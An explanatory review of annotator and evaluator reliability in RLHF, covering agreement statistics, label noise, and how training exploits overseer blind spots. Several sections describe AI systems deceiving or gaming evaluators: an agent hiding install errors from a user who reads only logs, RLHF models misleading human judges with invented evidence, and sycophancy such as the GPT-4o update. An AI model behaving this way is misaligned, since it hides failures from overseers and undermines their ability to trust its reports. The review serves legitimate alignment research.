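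An AI judge can agree with the average person better than most people do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) has a similar result for images, where four annotators agreed exactly 57.6% of the time and an AI judge matched their majority 67.9% of the time.

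These comparisons show that the judges have less random error than a single crowdworker, but they can't show whether the judges share the crowd's biases, because a judge that did would also score well. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority four to seven points more often than with the experts'. All three also reversed many of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and one did so in 45% of comparisons.

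AI judges also disagree with each other. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with one strong grader on only 51% of medical comparisons and with another on only 57%. In over 80% of the disagreements, one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, so graders picked opposite winners much less often than the low agreement rates imply.

### Hard items and easy ones

How often annotators agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *MKA* (2026), human raters agreed 99.8% of the time when they checked objective requirements, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law gave identical scores to only three of 20 statements. The second figure is low partly because it is harder for graders to agree on an exact score than on a yes or no.

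Subject matter has a smaller effect. For the research reports, kappa ranged from 0.50 in law and regulation to 0.35 in the arts, which correspond to accuracies of about 85% and 79%. Some of the apparent inaccuracy in the arts presumably reflects differences in taste.

Difficulty also varies within a task. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest summary comparisons and 80% on the easiest. The formula converts these rates into accuracies of 77% and 89%, and their average agreement of 73% into an accuracy of 84%. A developer who assumes 84% everywhere therefore overestimates the researchers' accuracy by about seven points on the hardest comparisons and underestimates it by about five on the easiest. If labels are weighted by their log-odds of being correct, a label on an easy comparison should count about 1.7 times as much as a label on a hard one.

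People have some idea of which of their choices are reliable. In the memory study, participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These rates imply accuracies of 85% and 71%. The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. In OpenAI's experience, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to omit. This suggests that weak preferences should be kept in training data but given less weight than strong ones.

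Comparisons also tend to get harder as models improve. Anthropic's preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from its earliest models, 70% for answers selected with a preference model, and 67% for answers from models trained with RLHF. The decline doesn't measure human error directly, since good answers are also harder for a preference model to tell apart. But agreement between GDPval's experts was also highest for the less capable models. A reliability estimate from an early round of training is therefore likely to be too high for later rounds.

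Differences between annotators can affect verdicts less than differences between the items they judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether AI answers to medical questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how lenient they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8% and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

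Borgohain and Mariathas treat that remainder as noise in how physicians respond to individual cases. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder must also include real differences between good and bad answers. For yes/no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which two people disagree. At a disagreement rate of about 22%, that is 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18, or roughly 61%. Leniency would then account for only about 4% of the disagreement.

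This suggests that methods which give each annotator a fixed pattern of errors, such as the Dawid–Skene model, would miss much of what matters here. But it doesn't prove that the physicians were equally accurate, since two people can approve the same share of answers while one makes more mistakes.

Borderline cases probably cause much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall but 48% for borderline abnormalities. In their own data, the odds of disagreement were 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore make the same physicians more reliable by giving them better information.

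### Eight reward models as a yardstick

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's public dialogue data with the preferences of eight reward models that had scored well on a benchmark, in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* None of the eight models agreed with the human label on 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%. They conclude that over 25% of the dataset is highly unreliable.

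This is close to the 24.5% error rate implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure, because the eight models can also be wrong. They were unanimous, for or against the human, on only 44% of comparisons. They were also trained on preference data, so they may share mistakes and provide much less evidence than eight independent judges would.

The reward models also could not mark both answers as bad. Three new annotators had that option and often used it for the harmlessness comparisons. This may be why the reward models gave low or no support to 39% of the harmlessness labels but only 21% of the helpfulness labels.

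The new annotators rechecked 160 comparisons and explained their choices. In 7.1% of the dataset, no reward model agreed with the original label. Yeh and colleagues examined the cases in this group where most of the new annotators also rejected the label, and classed 64% of them as clear mistakes. In one comparison from the group, the original annotator had preferred an answer that told a dog owner to ask the dog what it wanted for Christmas. The group's clear mistakes amount to at most about 4.6% of the dataset.

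Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% of the problems were clear mistakes. Most came from different thresholds for a good answer (37%), different criteria (29%) or subjective questions (28%). So the 25% figure is better understood as the share of labels open to dispute. The true error rate could be lower, or it could be higher if the reward models make the same mistakes as the annotators.

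Cleaning the disputed labels seemed to help. A Llama 3 model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models that guided the cleaning.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotations don't record a preference. In the PRISM dataset of real conversations, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People may have no settled opinion about a routine greeting but still have to give it a number.

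They also used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers might see a difference between them. Part of the variation between people is stable, though, since modelling individuals predicted the PluriHarms ratings better than modelling a consensus.

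Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each annotator an inconsistency score and simulated majority votes among five people. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. That figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

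The score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. It doesn't measure whether they give the same answer when asked the same question again. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates a safety question about self-injury from a request for instructions may get a worse score than someone who rates both near 100. The annotators scored as inconsistent may therefore not be making random errors, which weakens the evidence that ordinary pipelines overestimate them.

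Another problem is that strict annotators who give many ratings near 100, the top of the scale, have little room to vary, so their strictness may make them look consistent. The 18.6% therefore shows that verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that the remaining annotators are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

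They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This is a more direct test, but imprecise for individuals. With 20 repeats and a true self-agreement rate of 68%, the standard error is about ten points, and the range within one standard error corresponds to accuracies from 70% to 87%. That range is too wide to rank most annotators, though pooling the repeats would give a useful average for the dataset.

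### Which way current pipelines probably err

Standard published pipelines probably overestimate how reliable their annotators are. They usually treat each recorded choice as equally good evidence and don't account for mistakes on obvious comparisons, even though annotators contradict each other and themselves.

Uniformly overestimating annotators' reliability may do little harm, because it only rescales the reward scores. If the penalty on changing the model is fixed, this rescaling makes training more cautious. Anthropic's penalty was so small that its researchers thought it had very little effect, so it probably gave their training little of this protection.

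Rescaling can't correct overestimation that is concentrated in certain comparisons. Weighting all comparisons equally gives the hard ones too much influence, and the problem is likely to grow as answers improve. The problem is worst where annotators share a mistake, perhaps because nobody checks the facts or the system they are judging has misled them. High agreement makes such labels look trustworthy, so measuring agreement more carefully wouldn't reveal the error.

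Developers can also underestimate annotators when cleaning their data, by treating every disagreement as a mistake when some reflect different tastes or close calls. OpenAI's researchers found that leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least didn't improve their reward model, which suggests that even those labelers' choices contained useful information.

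## Evidence on overseer errors that training can exploit

Developers usually measure annotators' accuracy on a sample of a model's current outputs. Training then makes the kinds of outputs that annotators rate highly more common. If annotators overrate some bad outputs, training produces more of them, and an initially correct accuracy figure becomes an overestimate. The theory behind this problem is solid, but the evidence from real people and deployed systems is weaker, and some results that seem to show a misjudged overseer have other explanations.

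### Picking the best of 100

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad but look better to a reviewer than any of the good ones. The reviewer judges the other 99% correctly, and so is 99% accurate on a random sample. If a system generates 100 outputs and delivers the one with the highest rating, it delivers a bad one whenever the batch contains any. The probability of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

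The reviewer is therefore right about only 37% of the delivered outputs. As the system searches through more outputs for one the reviewer likes, it becomes more likely to deliver a bad one. It would do so about 10% of the time with ten outputs to choose from, and 99% of the time with 500.

This depends on the bad outputs looking best. A second reviewer who approves everything is also 99% accurate, but to this reviewer bad outputs look no better than good ones, so the system delivers a bad output 1% of the time. A third reviewer, also 99% accurate, might misjudge a random 1% of good outputs and a random 1% of bad ones. If the system picks at random from the outputs this reviewer approves, it delivers a bad one about once in 10,000 times.

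Gold questions may not reveal the first reviewer's blind spot. A test on 100 random outputs would contain no bad ones 37% of the time, and the reviewer would then get a perfect score. A developer would do better to test reviewers on the outputs that the system selects, and to check their answers against those of someone who doesn't share the blind spot.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Under the usual penalty $\lambda$ for changing the model, an output whose learned reward is $g$ points higher than the others' becomes $e^{g/\lambda}$ times as common relative to them. With $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 4.6 points raises a bad output's frequency from 1% to 50%.

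Even a slight bias can grow in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which bias in preference data tilts the reward toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then shifts the model's behavior. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, annotators pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. With β assumed to be 1, the learned reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A model that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 98% of the time if it is 0.05. A developer would need about 400 such comparisons to tell a 55% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence.

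### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Training can exploit some mistakes because the evaluator can't see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an evaluator who sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, of the events $s$, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what happened. The evaluator's preferences follow the noisy-choice formula, with the value expected under this belief in place of the true value $G$.

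Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited data, and apart from an added constant, it therefore learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s'),$$

which measures how good the events look. Lang and colleagues divide the gap between appearance and reality into two errors. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which events look better than they are, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which they look worse. They then compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, and define two failures:

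- In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the best one, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- In overjustification, the trained policy is worse than the best one, but the evaluator underestimates it less, because it pays a cost to make its work visible.

The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur if the trained policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof covers cases where the same events always produce the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error $E^+$ minus its average underestimation error $E^-$. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both. The same argument applies to DPO, which learns from the same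 preferences.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it, or try to install it while hiding any error messages. The user reads only the log, so if it doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose that, relative to skipping the installation, a success has a value of 6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The installation succeeds half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden.

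| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3 |
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors because showing them would look best only if the user were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. Once the agent always hides its errors, silence always means a hidden failure, so a level of suspicion that was about right for the untrained agent is far too low for the trained one.

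Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure. Skipping CUDA is now the best choice, but the user values it at −5.4. Trying openly is worth −3.9, and the user values it correctly. To avoid suspicion, the agent therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

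In a second example, a successful installation does not appear in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes reading. If the user thinks a missing entry is only 10% likely to mean success, the agent learns to produce the long log. If the user thinks it is 90% likely, the agent learns to skip the installation, because doing nothing earns most of the credit that a successful installation would.

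The learning algorithm overestimates both trusting and suspicious users by assuming they watched the whole task when they only read a log, though the resulting failures differ. Lang and colleagues tested their predictions with simulated users. In the first example, the agent's behavior changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so in all but four cases.

Lang and colleagues also told the learner exactly what the user would believe after each log. In three of four cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary RLHF hadn't. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was ready to hide a failure. The user's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, so the learner could give success with the hiding command an arbitrarily high value and still predict every choice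 correctly. More labels from the same user wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

### Modelling what evaluators believe and know

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model a person's beliefs about a smaller number of features, because nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Their example is an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong behavior. If the learner had access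 to these people's beliefs, it could attribute their rewards to grasping instead.

In this theory, the value of an event is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega.$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present in event $\xi$, and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback combines the same $R_\omega$ with the strengths they believe the features have. A learner given those beliefs can work out each $R_\omega$ from the feedback and then apply it to what really happened.

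This works only if the person's beliefs vary enough. If they think the hand lifted the ball every time they think it grasped the ball, their feedback reveals only the combined value of grasping and lifting. The learner must also be able to tell whether the hand really grasped the ball. Lang and Forré show that a rough model of someone's beliefs can be good enough if it can represent everything that the correct model can. They propose, but haven't tested, building one from the internal features of a large AI model.

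An annotator can also see a clip correctly but be wrong about what the system will do with the feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. In the clip, the car drives the cliff road perfectly, so the annotator prefers that route. If the trained car drives slightly worse, it may go over the edge. In the paper's human study, changing what annotators believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Its simulations show that annotators often shouldn't assume the agent will act perfectly.

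Dandekar and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an error of $\delta$ in the believed value of one action lowers the trained policy's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 100 times the original error, although the actual loss may be much smaller. These annotators would show no errors on a test in which they only had to pick the clip that showed better driving.

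Other evaluators see everything but don't know enough to judge it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given what they are likely to know. In tests where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, this adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

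A simple example shows why this could help. Suppose annotators always compare an accurate but plain answer with a polished but inaccurate one. On familiar topics, they choose the accurate answer 80% of the time. On unfamiliar topics, they can't spot the errors and choose the polished answer 80% of the time. If three quarters of the topics are unfamiliar, annotators choose the accurate answer only 35% of the time overall, and an ordinary reward model learns to score polished answers higher. If the developer sets β to zero for unfamiliar topics, the reward model learns only from the familiar ones and scores accurate answers higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points.

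Like the earlier method for detecting cognitive bias, this adjustment works only if the developer knows which judgements to distrust. It also can't supply knowledge the annotators lacked, so a reward model that favours accuracy may still fail to recognise an accurate answer on a topic they didn't understand. Training may then exploit the reward model's own mistakes.

### A human study of convincing wrong answers

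*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF creates this problem with real people. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

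Thirty-five experienced readers judged whether answers to questions were correct, and ten students with programming experience judged programs. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from models before and after RLHF. Participants did not know which model had produced each output, and they could earn more for correct judgements.

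For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from the Chatbot Arena website and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the language model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. RLHF raised people's approval in all three experiments but hardly improved correctness.

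| Experiment | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that both models got wrong. With the task-specific reward, people were right about the trained model only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. For the programs, their accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%, which reduces the log-odds weight that a judgement deserves by almost four fifths. A developer who kept using the accuracy measured before training would have badly overestimated these evaluators.

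The evaluators seemed to try as hard with the trained model as with the other one. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

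A later code review has greatly weakened the case that ordinary RLHF causes these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well). They think the bugs may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

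Wen and colleagues tested their training code by rewarding correct answers directly. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that the code worked, but the test evidently missed the problems that Chandna and colleagues describe. The reward for programs was also an obvious target for exploitation even without bugs, since passing two simple tests is much easier than writing a correct program. Wen and colleagues defended this reward as a fair imitation of their evaluators. Its correlation with the evaluators' ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. But a high correlation on ordinary programs doesn't show that the reward and the evaluators will still agree after training, for the same reason that 99% accuracy doesn't protect the reviewer in the best-of-100 example.

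The error rates still describe how people judged these models, so the study is evidence that people's accuracy can fall sharply when the outputs change. But it is no longer good evidence that a normal training pipeline produces outputs with this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

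In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after training that relied on user approval went wrong. The company released the new version of GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, concluded by April 27 that it was behaving badly, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

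OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI published a more detailed account on May 2. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

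Neither account says how much weight user approval had. They therefore don't support the common simplification that OpenAI trained the model mainly on thumbs-up ratings. A modest weight could have been enough. Suppose an agreeable answer scores one point higher than a frank one on user feedback and half a point lower on the primary reward. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, training favors the agreeable answer when

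$$w - 0.5\,(1-w) > 0,$$

which means when $w$ is above one third. A developer could cross that line by adding a new signal without making the old one any less accurate.

It is less clear that OpenAI had misjudged its users' reliability. A thumbs-up may accurately report that someone liked an answer and still be unreliable evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update might have contributed to the sycophancy, including some that had nothing to do with ratings. Without results for the same update with and without the new signal, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from trusting approval too much.

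The decision to release the model is a clearer case. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

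This estimate had an identifiable weakness, although a single bad outcome doesn't prove it was wrong. User trials measure approval through ratings, preferences and usage, and the model had just been trained partly on user ratings. If that training had made the model better at winning approval, the model would have done better in the trial whether or not its answers had improved. The trial was therefore not an independent check on the training, while the testers' opinions were closer to one. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

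### How language models judge people's choices

In the examples so far, developers and training algorithms misjudged people. A trained language model's responses can also imply an estimate of how reliable people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 gambling problems. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. A choice counted as rational if it had the higher expected value.

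When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with this standard of rational choice, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational behavior, which was closer to what people did.

This is good evidence that the models overestimated people's reliability at choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. In the noisy-choice formula, this means the assumed β was too high. The models also gave almost no sign of expecting people to differ. With step-by-step reasoning, a model typically made the same prediction every time, which made some of them less accurate. For GPT-4-Turbo, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the average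 squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, because a prediction that everyone will choose A is far off when people split 60 to 40.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of prediction. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.28 with the rational standard, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A person who prefers a guaranteed $5 to a gamble worth slightly more on average may also dislike risk, in which case the choice isn't a mistake. The models would still have mispredicted the choice, but they wouldn't have overestimated the person's ability to get what they want.

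Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to how a system learns from an overseer. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets or electric shocks by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and at 0.97 with people's ranking.

The second result doesn't establish an overestimate of reliability, though it resembles one. The rational model was a noisy-choice formula with β fixed at 1, so a model that matched it wasn't treating people as perfect. A ranking also shows only which choices are stronger evidence, not how strong the evidence is. Two learners with very different values of β could produce nearly the same ranking but differ greatly in how confident they were about what the person liked. Nobody knew what the people in the examples really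 preferred, so the test couldn't show whether the inferences were wrong.

### How language models respond to contradiction

A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken user may have overestimated the user's reliability, or training that rewarded agreement may have taught it to give in however unreliable the user seems. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling the model how accurate an adviser is and comparing its response with the one Bayes' rule implies.

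In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave a language model two-choice questions about the latitude of cities and recorded its confidence in its answers. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. In some trials, they hid the model's own first answer from it.

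Most of the detailed results are for Google's Gemma 3 12B. When its first answer was hidden, the model switched answers in 85% of the trials where the adviser disagreed. The rate rose with the adviser's stated accuracy, as it should, but was much too high. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its first answer, which is the same break-even point as in the one-reviewer case.

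| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed to keep the first answer, by Bayes' rule | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma treated an opposing adviser with a stated accuracy of 60% roughly as it should have treated one who was right 92% of the time. It often switched to the adviser's answer even when the adviser was no better than chance. Some of these changes were random, since Gemma also changed its answer in about 12% of trials with no advice, but that rate is far too low to explain the difference.

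However, if Gemma had only overestimated the adviser, it should also have overreacted when the adviser agreed with it. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Confidence that is already high has less room to rise, but this doesn't explain the gap. If a model starts out 80% confident and treats a 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate, its confidence would move 2.9 times as far as it should after disagreement, and still 1.7 times as far after agreement.

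Contradiction itself therefore seems to have had an extra effect, which no single estimate of the adviser's accuracy can reproduce. A lower estimate would bring the response to disagreement closer to Bayes' rule, but would make the model give agreement too little weight. The experiment can't show what causes this extra effect. Training that rewards agreement is one possibility, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare models with and without such training.

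When Gemma could see its first answer, as it would in an ordinary chat, it changed its mind in only 39% of trials after opposing advice. Seeing the answer made it more confident even when the adviser gave no opinion, which partly offset its overreaction to contradiction. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high when it was visible. A user who saw it refuse to back down might conclude that it underestimated people, but after adjusting for the effect of seeing its own answer, the researchers found that it still gave the contradiction about twice its proper weight. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed similar biases. None of these tests involved a human adviser, and they stated the adviser's accuracy, which a chatbot would have to estimate for a real user.
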